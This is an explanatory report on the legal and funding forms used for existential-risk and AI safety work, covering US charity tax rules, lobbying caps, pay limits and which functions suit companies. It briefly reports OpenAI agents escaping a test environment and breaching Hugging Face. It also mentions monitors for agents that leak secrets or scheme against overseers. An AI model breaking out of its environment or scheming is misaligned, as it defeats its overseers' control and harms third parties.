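# Organisational forms for existential-risk work that charities cannot do

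## Why is most existential-risk work done by charities?

Existential risks are events that could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced AI. The existential-risk ecosystem consists of the researchers, charities, companies, funders and service providers that work to prevent such events. Most of its organisations are charities, which have no owners and may not distribute profit. That form suits much of the work but obstructs some of it, and founders and funders disagree about how often a different form would work better. US law matters most here because most of the money and organisations are in the United States.

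Most of the work now concerns AI. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems safe. Redwood Research, for example, studies AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it acts against its developers' wishes. Evaluators such as METR test what new models can do. Policy groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI advise governments, and training programmes such as BlueDot Impact bring new people into the field. Support organisations run shared offices, employ the staff of small projects and process grants. Outside AI, SecureBio works on pandemics, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters works on food supplies after a global catastrophe. By rough counts, a little over a thousand people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, including teams inside AI companies and government institutes.

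### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder, a grant-maker that until now has mostly spent the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its biosecurity grants are smaller, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 up to September.

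Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of funders by a small grant-making platform, counts more of Coefficient's programmes and puts its 2025 giving at $409 million. The other funders with a 2025 figure in the survey gave about $157 million in total, so Coefficient gave roughly 72% of the money. For 2026 the survey's estimates add up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient's share falls to 54%, mainly because the survey adds an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and because giving by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy rises to $200 million. These sums are approximate because some money is counted twice, once when Coefficient grants it to a smaller funder and again when that funder passes it on, and because the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026.

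Funding is also more concentrated than a list of funders suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was long financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn alone, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main 2026 round. Individual charities can depend heavily on the same source. Epoch AI, a charity that publishes data on AI progress, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone on its donor page, *Our funding*. There is some movement towards a broader donor base. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though that figure covers all its causes, including global health.

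### The basic legal forms

In US law a charity is an organisation exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors may deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The charity may charge customers and run a surplus, but it has no owners who could receive that surplus.

A private foundation is a charity funded by one or a few donors, and it faces stricter rules than a charity with broad public support. The most important one in this field is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that the couple chose not to hire grant-making staff at Good Ventures. They worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to set up a separate team, which later became Coefficient Giving, so that other donors could also use its research.

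A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that houses a project with no charitable status of its own and receives donations for it. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the grant for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, went to a sponsor called Ashgro.

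A company is an entity whose owners may receive its profits. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company whose directors must by law balance the shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic use this form, as do many smaller AI companies.

| Form | Owner | Who controls it | Sources of money | What happens to a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Nobody | A board of directors or trustees | Donations, grants, fees | Stays in the charity for its purpose |
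| Private foundation | Nobody | A board, often including the donor | One or a few donors; investment returns | Stays in the foundation for later grants |
| Donor-advised fund | The host charity | The host charity, normally following the donor's advice | The donor; investment returns | Stays in the account for later grants |
| Project at a fiscal sponsor | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor's board in law; the project's leaders day to day | Donations to the sponsor, less its fee | Stays with the sponsor for the project |
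| Company | Shareholders | Directors whom the shareholders elect | Investors, lenders, customers | Goes back into the business or out to shareholders |
| PBC | Shareholders | Elected directors with a duty to balance profit and public benefit | Investors, lenders, customers | Goes back into the business or out to shareholders |

The most important difference for the rest of the argument is equity, a share in the ownership of a company. Investors buy equity in the hope of profit, and employees may receive it as part of their pay. A charity has no ownership to sell, so it cannot offer equity to either group.

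### Why founders chose the charity

Part of the explanation is historical. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, and to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A small group of private donors paid for the early work. They report that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then his institute's main donor, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Even then, the company that set out to build general AI could offer an investor a return, but the institute concerned about the consequences had nothing to sell and continued to rely on donations.

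Economists would call the institute's output a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and the producer cannot stop non-payers from benefiting. Suppose a new safety technique costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $50,000 to each of 1,000 organisations, or $50 million in total. No single organisation would spend $10 million to gain $50,000, and once the technique is published, each can use it without paying. The incentive to wait for someone else to pay is stronger when the benefit is a lower chance of human extinction, since that benefit reaches everyone alive and everyone who might live later. Governments usually pay for public goods out of taxes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, argued in an interview that philanthropy has to pay for AI safety expertise until governments are ready to regulate, and that Redwood Research would clearly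 not exist without it (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

This is a strong argument for donations, but it applies to particular outputs, not to safety work as a whole. A published paper on deceptive AI is a public good, but software that monitors one customer's AI agents is an ordinary product, because the seller can withhold it from anyone who does not pay. *Don't default to nonprofit*, a Manifund essay (Carol N and Austin, 2026), draws this distinction, arguing that a company can earn money only from benefits it can withhold, and only from users who can pay.

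Tax gave founders a further reason to choose a charity. Carol N and Austin calculate this advantage for a donor who saves tax at 37%. From each dollar of pre-tax income, the donor can give a full dollar to a charity or 63 cents to a company, so the charity receives about 59% more (1 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.59). They argue that a company's chance of growth can outweigh this. If the company form added a ten-percentage-point chance of becoming ten times larger, expected size would rise by about 90%. The arithmetic is right, but the ten points are hypothetical, and a larger organisation does not necessarily prevent more harm.

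The last reason is that donors can more easily trust a charity to spend their money on its mission. A donor who pays for research on catastrophic risk can seldom check whether it worked, because success means that no catastrophe happens. If the recipient had owners, they could skimp on the research and keep the difference, and the donor might never find out. A charity's founders give up that option when they choose the form. This assurance is limited, because staff still want their salaries to continue and a charity with one dominant funder has reason to do what that funder rewards. Carol N and Austin expect every organisation, whatever its form, to drift towards its source of income.

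### Why the default is in question

Some safety work now has customers. Carol N and Austin point to Apollo Research, Goodfire and Gray Swan, which sell monitoring tools, security testing or interpretability tools (software for examining a model's internal workings) to AI developers and to businesses that use AI. Developers also call on outside experts after accidents. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, researchers from Redwood and METR spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The case is mixed evidence for a market, because a leading developer needed the expertise but donors had paid to build it.

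Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, both began as nonprofits and later spun off companies, citing the need to grow. Apollo still had access to philanthropic money after the change, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant list gives the recipient as Apollo Research PBC. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants in the field, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, according to Manifund.

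The supply of donations may soon grow enormously. Anthropic listed its shares in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund, and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Paying out 10% of that a year would provide $37 billion annually. If 5% of the annual payout went to AI safety, it would match everything that the funders in Manifund's survey expected to give in 2026.

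Little of this money has arrived. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, share prices may fall, and the new donors may prefer other causes. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much it will receive. TNW also points out that funding for scrutiny of AI companies would depend on the value of those companies, so a crash in AI shares would shrink it. This weakens the argument from trust, since a charity without owners can still depend on donors whose wealth is tied to the firms it studies.

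People in the field disagree about what new money would mean for charities. Carol N and Austin doubt that philanthropy can absorb it, because the number of competent grant-makers could not grow a hundredfold even if funding did, whereas investors and customers already allocate money on that scale. Ben Stewart, who works at Longview but was giving a personal view, replied that abundant donations would remove many of the drawbacks of being a charity, because grants would become larger and quicker to obtain, and that this might be the best time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit. Coefficient Giving's recent record supports both views. It approved $10 million for a new institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety just 12 days after the first conversation. But it also names staff time as the main limit on its own growth, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment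 post from its AI teams, describes tens of billions of dollars as dependent on a tiny number of advisers.

### Prohibitions, caps and funding gaps

The dispute is easier to settle case by case, because a charity may fail to do something for different reasons. Sometimes the law forbids the work. A US charity may not campaign for or against a candidate for public office, and it cannot raise capital by selling shares. More money would not remove these restrictions, so the work needs another legal form.

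In other cases the law permits the activity but caps or slows it. A charity may lobby for legislation only up to a limit, and a private foundation that wants to fund a company must do extra checks. Whether this matters depends on how close an organisation comes to the limit and how much delay it can tolerate. Careful legal work or a second organisation alongside the charity may be enough.

In the remaining cases, the law allows a charity to do the work, but donors will not fund it on the scale it needs, or nobody has time to assess the request. These funding gaps can close quickly. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, nearly as much as it had committed to its entire AI safety portfolio in 2024. A founder who set up a company in 2024 only because no donor would give that much might choose differently now.

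The difference in pay between charities and AI companies is partly a funding gap and partly the result of a prohibition. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, has lost staff to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for three or four times their former pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. Donors could narrow the difference with larger grants, and Coefficient now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. But charities are prohibited from offering equity, as companies do, and can at best offer cash in its place.

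## What does charity law forbid, cap or slow down?

US charity law works mainly by attaching conditions to a tax exemption. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, enforces them. A charity that breaks a ban can lose its exemption, while one that exceeds a cap is normally taxed before it faces anything worse. Other rules only require procedures, which take time and add legal fees. Charities can charge fees, own companies and pay high salaries, though the caps and procedures that apply are easy to mistake for bans.

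### Bans

Under the basic ban on private profit, none of a charity's earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual, according to the IRS's *Exemption requirements*. The ban has no minimum amount, so a founder who takes even 1% of the annual surplus, as an owner would, breaks the rule. The founder can still draw a fair salary, because that is a cost of doing the work.

A charity therefore cannot sell equity. A share is a claim on future profits and on whatever remains when the organisation closes, and a charity can grant neither. Its founding documents must permanently dedicate its assets to exempt purposes (Nonprofit Law Blog, *Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)(3)*). A charity may still borrow at interest, so a team that needs $50 million for computing hardware before it has any revenue can approach lenders as well as donors.

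A charity must also avoid serving the private interests of outsiders. Some private benefit is unavoidable, since every AI developer gains a little when a charity publishes a better safety test, but a substantial benefit puts the charity's tax exemption at risk. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Obtaining and Maintaining §501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Status* takes its definition from *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), in which the Tax Court looked for benefits to outsiders that were more than incidental. The academy trained campaign workers who went on to work for Republican candidates, and the court refused it an exemption. The same reasoning could apply to a charity that trained researchers for a single AI company, or that tested one company's models and shared the results only with that company.

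Charities may not campaign in elections at all, however little they spend on it. In July 2025 the IRS and a group of religious plaintiffs asked a federal court in Texas to approve an agreement that would have relaxed the ban for two churches. The court dismissed the case on 31 March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement*. The IRS now decides how strictly to police churches, as Bloomberg Government's *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling* (2026) reports. The case did not relax the ban for AI safety charities.

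### Fees, surpluses and subsidiaries

An evaluator set up as a charity could charge an AI developer $500,000 for tests that cost $400,000 and spend the other $100,000 on free research. The $100,000 would still be taxable if the charity sold tests regularly and the testing itself did not contribute substantially to its purpose. Profit from such an activity is unrelated business income, which is taxed at the ordinary corporate rate of 21%.

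The law sets no fixed percentage cap on unrelated business, but a charity that exists mainly to run an unrelated business can lose its exemption. Courts also consider how commercial the whole operation is. In 1978 the Tax Court refused an exemption to B.S.W. Group, which planned to sell consulting to other nonprofits at about cost. A support organisation that sells accounting or recruitment to existential-risk charities faces the same problem, because a service is not charitable just because its customers are charities.

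Research for clients has its own rules. Treasury regulations do not count the ordinary testing of commercial products as scientific research, but the tax code exempts the research income of an organisation that mainly does fundamental research and makes the results freely available. An evaluator's tax bill may therefore depend on how much its tests advance the science and how much of the work it publishes. Congress created a separate exempt category for organisations that test for public safety, but the IRS notes that donors cannot deduct gifts to them, so the category would suit only an evaluator that could fund itself from fees.

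A charity can put a business that does not fit its purpose into a subsidiary. *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (Nonprofit Law Blog, 2026) reports that lawyers at the American Bar Association's October meeting listed a charity with a wholly owned company among the common types of affiliation. The company pays tax on its profits, and the charity can normally receive dividends from it tax-free. The company can also sell shares to investors and grant them to staff. The two may share employees and offices, but they should keep their finances, governance and intellectual property separate. The charity may not subsidise the company's non-charitable activities, so the company must pay a fair price for anything of value it takes over.

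### Lobbying

Charities may lobby up to a limit. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation by contacting legislators and their staff or by urging the public to contact them. It does not include commenting on a regulator's draft rule, or publishing a bill analysis that gives the facts fully enough for readers to form their own view and does not urge them to contact legislators.

By default, lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's activities, and no statute defines "substantial". Most charities other than private foundations and churches can replace this vague test with a spending limit by filing a short form, known as the section 501(h) election. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the formula. For a charity that spends $10 million a year on its exempt purposes, the allowance is:

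- 20% of the first $500,000 = $100,000
- 15% of the next $500,000 = $75,000
- 10% of the next $500,000 = $50,000
- 5% of the remaining $8.5 million = $425,000

The charity may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying. It may spend all of this on direct contact with legislators, but no more than a quarter, $162,500, on appeals to the public.

The formula reaches $1 million when annual spending reaches $17 million, and it stops there.

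| Annual spending | Lobbying allowance | Share of spending | Of which appeals to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% | $162,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% | $250,000 |

Congress set the $1 million ceiling in 1976 and has never raised it, although prices have risen more than fivefold since then.

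The first penalty is moderate. If the $10 million charity spent $850,000 on lobbying in one year, it would owe 25% of the $200,000 excess, or $50,000. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying spending over four years exceeded $3.9 million, which is 150% of its $2.6 million allowance for that period. A similar test applies separately to appeals to the public.

Charities that do not make the election run a greater risk, because a single year of excessive lobbying can end their exemption, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*. The IRS says a charity that loses its exemption this way would owe a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5%. For charities that do make the election, only spending counts towards the limit, so volunteers can lobby without using it up.

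The $650,000 lobbying cap is enough to pay for perhaps three full-time lobbyists, which is plenty for a research charity with an occasional interest in legislation. The cap constrains very large charities and groups whose main aim is to pass a law. They usually set up a separate social welfare organisation, which may lobby without limit.

### Pay

No law sets a maximum salary. A charity may pay reasonable compensation, which Treasury regulations define as what similar organisations, taxable or exempt, would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. A board may therefore look at salaries in AI companies when it sets a research director's pay. If board members with no stake in the decision approve the amount in advance, using data on comparable jobs, and record their reasons promptly, the IRS must presume that the pay is reasonable unless it has evidence to the contrary.

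Penalties apply when a charity overpays someone with substantial influence over it. Suppose an executive whose work is worth $400,000 receives $600,000. The executive owes a tax of 25% of the $200,000 excess, or $50,000, and must also return the excess with interest. If the executive doesn't return it in time, they owe a further tax of 200% of that excess, or $400,000. Managers who knowingly approved the payment owe 10%, which here is $20,000, the maximum for one transaction.

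Charities owe a separate tax on very high pay, even when it is reasonable. Under a 2017 law, the employer owes 21% of any pay above $1 million, as Ropes & Gray's *IRS Announces Intent to Issue Regulations on Expanded Executive Compensation Excise Tax* (2026) explains. The tax originally covered a charity's five best-paid employees. For tax years that begin after 31 December 2025, it covers almost any current or former employee, according to PwC's *Forthcoming Section 4960 regulations will address expanded covered employee definition* (2026). A charity that pays ten researchers $1.5 million each would now owe $105,000 per researcher, or $1.05 million in total. Moving part of a salary to a subsidiary does not generally help, because the law adds together pay from related organisations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The IRS said in a June 2026 notice that it would keep some exceptions,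 and organisations may rely on the notice until the IRS proposes regulations, according to EY (2026).

The tax adds 7% to the cost of a $1.5 million job. The lack of equity is a much greater handicap in competing with AI companies, because a charity can match the value of shares on the day they are granted but not the chance of a large gain. Suppose a company offers a researcher $400,000 in salary and shares worth $400,000. A well-funded charity could offer $800,000 in cash without owing the excise tax. But if the company's value then rises tenfold, the shares are worth $4 million. To match that outcome, the charity would have had to pay $4.4 million in cash, plus $714,000 in excise tax, and defend the amount as reasonable.

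A company can also offer shares without spending cash, whereas a charity must pay its whole offer out of donations or fees. Equity is not better for every researcher, since shares in a failed start-up are worth nothing. An evaluator also benefits if its staff own no shares in the companies they test. But charities have to recruit from the same small pool as companies whose shares have recently risen enormously, and salary alone cannot match those gains.

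### Extra rules for private foundations

Private foundations face these general rules and several more, and a charity that depends on one dominant funder can become a private foundation without intending to. The main test of public support requires at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from the public, and gifts from any one private donor count only up to 2% of the total. For example, a charity might raise $8 million a year from one foundation and $2 million from many small donors. Over five years, only $1 million of the foundation's $40 million would count, along with the small donors' $10 million, so public support would be $11 million out of $50 million, or 22%. The charity would have to rely on a looser test, which requires 10% and evidence that it is seeking wider support. Grants from other public charities, including the hosts of donor-advised funds, generally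 count in full.

| Rule | What a private foundation may not do | First tax on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing | Trade with, lend to or rent from its donors, its managers or their families | 10% of the amount for each year, paid by the insider |
| Business holdings | Own, together with its insiders, more than 20% of a company's voting shares (35% if outsiders control the company) | 10% of the value of the excess |
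| Risky investments | Invest in a way that endangers its charitable work | 10% of the investment, with a further 10% for managers who knew |
| Grants to individuals | Pay for travel or study without IRS approval of its selection procedure | 20% of the grant |
| Grants to companies and other non-charities | Make the grant without supervising it | 20% of the grant |
| Lobbying | Spend anything on it | 20% of the spending |

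The self-dealing rule applies even when a deal favours the foundation. A foundation may not buy computing time at half price from a company its main donor controls, though it may accept the time as a gift. It may also pay insiders reasonable salaries for work it needs.

The 20% limit on business holdings is more likely to restrict stakes in new safety companies than in the large AI developers. A donor who owns 1% of a developer can give that stake to a foundation without coming near the limit. If the same donor owned 15% of a small safety start-up, the foundation could normally add only another 5%. A foundation has at least five years to dispose of any excess it receives as a gift, and the limit does not cover a company whose business serves the foundation's charitable purpose. Donor-advised funds face the same limit.

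The rule on risky investments allows them if the managers took ordinary care when they invested, considering the portfolio as a whole, so a start-up's later failure does not prove a breach. The rule exempts program-related investments, which serve mainly a charitable purpose.

Grants to individuals are slower to set up. A foundation that wants to pay for independent study needs the IRS to approve its procedures in advance, according to Adler & Colvin's *Expenditure Responsibility*. After that, it does not need approval for each grant. Public charities do not need this advance approval, which is one reason to route small research grants through them. A donor-advised fund cannot make grants to individuals.

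A foundation can give money to a company if it follows a procedure called expenditure responsibility, which the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes. The foundation first looks into the company's history, managers and practices. An officer of the company then signs a written agreement that commits the company to use the money only for the grant's charitable purpose, repay anything it spends otherwise, keep records and report every year. The agreement must also bar the company from using the grant for lobbying or elections. Finally, the foundation reports the grant to the IRS on its annual return.

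None of this requires permission from the IRS, and a grant-maker with standard documents can repeat it cheaply. But failing any part makes the whole grant taxable. In one ruling, the IRS taxed a grant that a foundation had left off its original return and reported only in a later correction. If the company misuses the grant, the foundation can still avoid the tax by taking reasonable steps to recover the money and suspending further payments.

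The same procedure covers loans and program-related investments, which the IRS treats as grants for this purpose. The procedure is also one way to fund a foreign organisation; another is to establish that the organisation is equivalent to a US public charity, as the IRS explains.

### What a charity must publish

Most charities file an annual return, Form 990, that anyone can read. It shows income and spending, names most US organisations to which the charity gave more than $5,000, and gives the pay of directors, officers and the best-paid staff. Charities must report the names of large contributors to the IRS, but donors' identities generally stay confidential (Congressional Research Service, 2010). A taxpayers' group sued in July 2026 to stop the IRS collecting these names (Cohn, 2026, *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists*). Private foundations have less privacy because their public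 returns also name their donors and list their grants and investments.

Disclosure duties make sensitive work harder without preventing it. A biosecurity charity does not have to describe a dangerous experiment on its tax return, and Treasury regulations do not require it to publish every finding as long as the research is for the public's benefit. But the return names its leaders and may name its largest contractors, so an attacker could learn who runs its laboratory or its computer security. A private US company has no equivalent duty to publish its accounts, but that secrecy would also make it harder for donors and journalists to check how it used its money or influence.

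### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 tax law slightly reduced the tax advantage of giving to charity. Since January 2026, donors who itemise their deductions can deduct only the part of their giving above a floor (Nonprofit Law Blog, *WCTEO 2026 Selected Highlights*). The law also limited the saving for donors in the top bracket to 35 cents per dollar. At that rate, the 59% advantage that Carol N and Austin calculated for charities falls to about 54% (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54), before accounting for the floor.

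Fiscal sponsors face greater uncertainty. The tax code does not mention sponsorship, which rests on IRS guidance and custom, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). In April 2026 the Treasury said it would revise Form 990 to collect more information about sponsored projects (Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative*). H.R. 9721 would go further by requiring accounts for each project and taxing "improper conduit arrangements" at up to 20% at first, and up to 100% later if the parties did not correct them, according to BDO's *Proposed Tax-Exempt Transparency Rules Could Reshape Nonprofit Reporting Requirements*. The committee approved the bill by 23 votes to 15 on 22 July.

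The bill would mean more paperwork for sponsors such as Ashgro. The tax on conduits should worry them less if they really control the money. In what lawyers call Model A, the project is an internal programme of the sponsor and the project's leaders act as the sponsor's agents, according to Nonprofit Law Blog.

Another bill that the committee approved that day, H.R. 9771, could affect advocacy. Under it, a nonprofit that accepted any contribution from a foreign national could not give to a social welfare organisation for the next two years. Independent Sector's *House Committee Advances Nonprofit Bills in Partisan Markup* warns that one foreign gift could keep a charity out of lobbying coalitions, which are often social welfare organisations. The bill would affect existential-risk nonprofits more than most, because one of their main donors, Jaan Tallinn, is Estonian.

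Enforcement has also become more political. In September 2026 two Democratic senators wrote to the Treasury about press reports that officials were preparing to revoke the exemptions of left-leaning groups before the midterm elections. Their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) names groups including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, but none that works mainly on AI. Ordinary revocation is slow and includes an examination, an appeal and access to the courts, according to Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026).

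The government may soon use a faster way to suspend a charity's tax exemption. The UnPopulist's *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials have spent months on an order under section 501(p), which suspends the exemption of groups that the government links to terrorism. A group could not challenge the suspension on tax grounds and would probably have to sue to show that it had no such links. The immediate danger to AI safety charities looks small, but a charity, unlike a company, depends for its donations on a tax status that the government can attack.

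### England and Wales

Charity law in England and Wales sets no percentage cap on lobbying. A charity may campaign for a change in the law if the change would further its charitable purpose, but it may not have a political purpose or make political activity its only activity. It may never support a party or candidate. If its trustees could justify the spending, a charity with a £10 million budget could in principle spend £3 million in one year campaigning on an AI bill, far more than a US charity of the same size could.

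Charity law in England and Wales is stricter than US law about paying board members. US charities may pay their directors, and a founder can be both a director and the paid chief executive. In England and Wales, trustees normally serve unpaid, and a charity needs authority from its governing document, the regulator or a court to pay a trustee for serving on the board or as an employee. A founder who needs a salary therefore often becomes a chief executive with no vote on the board.

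A founder who wants pay, control and some outside investment can instead form a community interest company, a British form available since 2005. It may pay its directors and sell shares, but it does not receive a charity's tax reliefs. The law requires it to keep its assets for the community's benefit, and dividends to private investors may not exceed 35% of the profits available for distribution. If the company closes, shareholders can recover no more than the price at which it issued their shares. These limits may suit a patient lender or a local investor, but they rule out the large gains that venture capital funds need to cover their losses.

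## Which functions do charities serve badly, and which should they keep?

Four questions help a founder judge whether a piece of work could live on something other than donations:

1. Who benefits from it?
2. Can any of them pay?
3. Can the seller exclude people who do not pay?
4. Would the payer's money distort the work?

Carol N and Austin end their July 2026 essay by urging founders to ask the first two questions. They also discuss exclusion and distortion, but both should be part of the test itself. Exclusion matters because people seldom pay for a public good they can get for free. Distortion matters because a customer may want something other than what the founder set out to provide. For example, an AI developer might pay for an honest safety report but pay more for a flattering one.

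Ability to pay is also a matter of degree. In a reply to the essay, Ben Stewart pointed out that large and powerful organisations can pay the most but are seldom the ones that need help. People not yet born, who have a great deal at stake in preventing extinction, can pay nothing.

Good answers to all four questions are a reason to charge for the work, which a charity can also do. A company becomes necessary only when the work also needs investors' money or staff who expect shares.

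| Function | Who could pay | Can the seller exclude non-payers? | Could the money distort the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools for AI agents | Businesses that use agents | Yes | Somewhat: customers may care more about everyday errors than catastrophes |
| Hardware for verifying AI use | AI developers, data centres, governments | Yes for devices, no for published designs | Yes, if the buyer is the party under inspection |
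| Model testing | AI developers, their customers, governments | Yes for private tests | Yes, if the developer pays for a verdict on itself |
| Shared offices and support | Existential-risk organisations, mostly with donors' money | Yes | Little |
| Basic alignment research | Hardly anyone except donors and governments | No, once published | Yes, if the payer wants to keep the results |
| Watchdogs over AI developers | Developers and their rivals | No | Yes, severely |
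| Public advocacy | Industries with a stake in the outcome | No | Yes |

### Work that has customers

Building monitoring tools is the function most clearly suited to a company. When Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor to become a PBC in January 2026, it said that demand was growing fast and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also raised a first round of investment, led by 50Y, to pay for product development (Apollo Research, 2026). Its product, Watcher, lets security teams control the AI agents that write their company's code.

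It is unclear whether these customers want the same thing as the founders. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes monitors for immediate problems, such as agents that leak secrets, and more distant ones, such as agents that scheme against their overseers. Before GPT-5 came out, Eric, a co-founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch, listed ideas for safety companies and expected customers to monitor mostly mundane failures. If he is right, engineers will spend their time on problems such as leaked passwords, and that work may not help to catch scheming. *The case for AGI safety products* makes it a condition of such a business that improving the product for customers also makes the most advanced AI safer. Apollo plans to meet this condition by using customer feedback to improve its monitors and by publishing what it learns. It also expects philanthropy to keep supporting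 its governance work and some of its research, so customers and donors will pay for different functions inside one company.

Apollo also tests models for leading AI developers through the same PBC. Developers can afford to pay for this, and a tester can refuse to work for free. But Eric warned that a testing business would compete with nonprofits that charge nothing, and perhaps with compulsory government audits. A donor who funds one evaluator to test for free may therefore make it harder for another to survive on fees. The developer also pays for the assessment of its own product, which is a familiar conflict of interest in auditing. These problems make the case for using a company weaker for model testing than for monitoring, even though the same people may be good at both.

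Verification hardware has plausible buyers, but hardly any product exists. Devices built into or around AI chips would let an operator prove what its computers are or aren't doing without revealing anything else. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* finds demand among AI developers, data centres and their customers, but describes the available technology as meagre. Governments might want it too. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives the example of a treaty between the United States and China that the hardware could help verify, but governments have little reason to buy it until they agree on something to verify.

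Donors have therefore paid for early work. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) records a grant round for this technology on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. Longview offered between $2 million and $10 million for prototypes, tests of existing security and possibly a focused research organisation. Ulyssean, a start-up that Entrepreneur First lists among its companies, does related commercial work, building software and hardware for critical operations in AI data centres. Its chief executive, Jacob Lagerros, previously co-founded the nonprofit Lightcone.

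A company that sold verification devices would need both sides to trust it. The buyer would often be the party under inspection, and a rival government would have little reason to trust a secret design. Publishing the design would help, but competitors could then copy it. This is a reason for donors to pay for an open design and for companies to manufacture it.

Shared offices pass the test more easily but would still gain little from becoming companies. Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, belongs to the charity Manifund. Carol N and Austin, who runs Manifund, list it among organisations that can charge others in AI safety for their services. Many of those customers live on grants, so the fees are partly donors' money passed on. Charging still helps show which desks are needed, since a charity that must pay for its desks will give up the ones it does not need. But the market is too small to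 interest most investors, and fees do not remove the need for donors. Austin complained that Mox's fundraising had stalled for weeks to months while each funder asked why another was not paying.

### Work that should stay with charities

Basic alignment research has no obvious customer. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $79,000 for an algorithm-design project of the Agent Foundations Field Network, according to a copy of its grant list at Longterm Wiki. The money went to Ashgro, the project's fiscal sponsor. Work on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, is a public good once the researchers publish it. A company could keep the results secret and sell them to one developer, but the public would then lose most of the benefit.

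Watchdogs could find people to pay them, but those people would probably have a stake in the findings. Carol N and Austin say that an organisation that polices AI developers should probably not take their money. Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's runaway agents in July, is a charity, though it had OpenAI's cooperation. Other scrutiny is openly hostile, such as the open letter covered in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, which tried to block OpenAI's restructuring on the grounds that it would dismantle safeguards against the profit motive. OpenAI would hardly have paid for that letter. A competitor might have, but its money would have made the signatories' motives suspect.

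A charity's donors may have conflicts of interest, but the charity can refuse a particular donor and look for others. A watchdog company would need customers who want criticism of AI developers but have no commercial interest in it, and there are few such customers.

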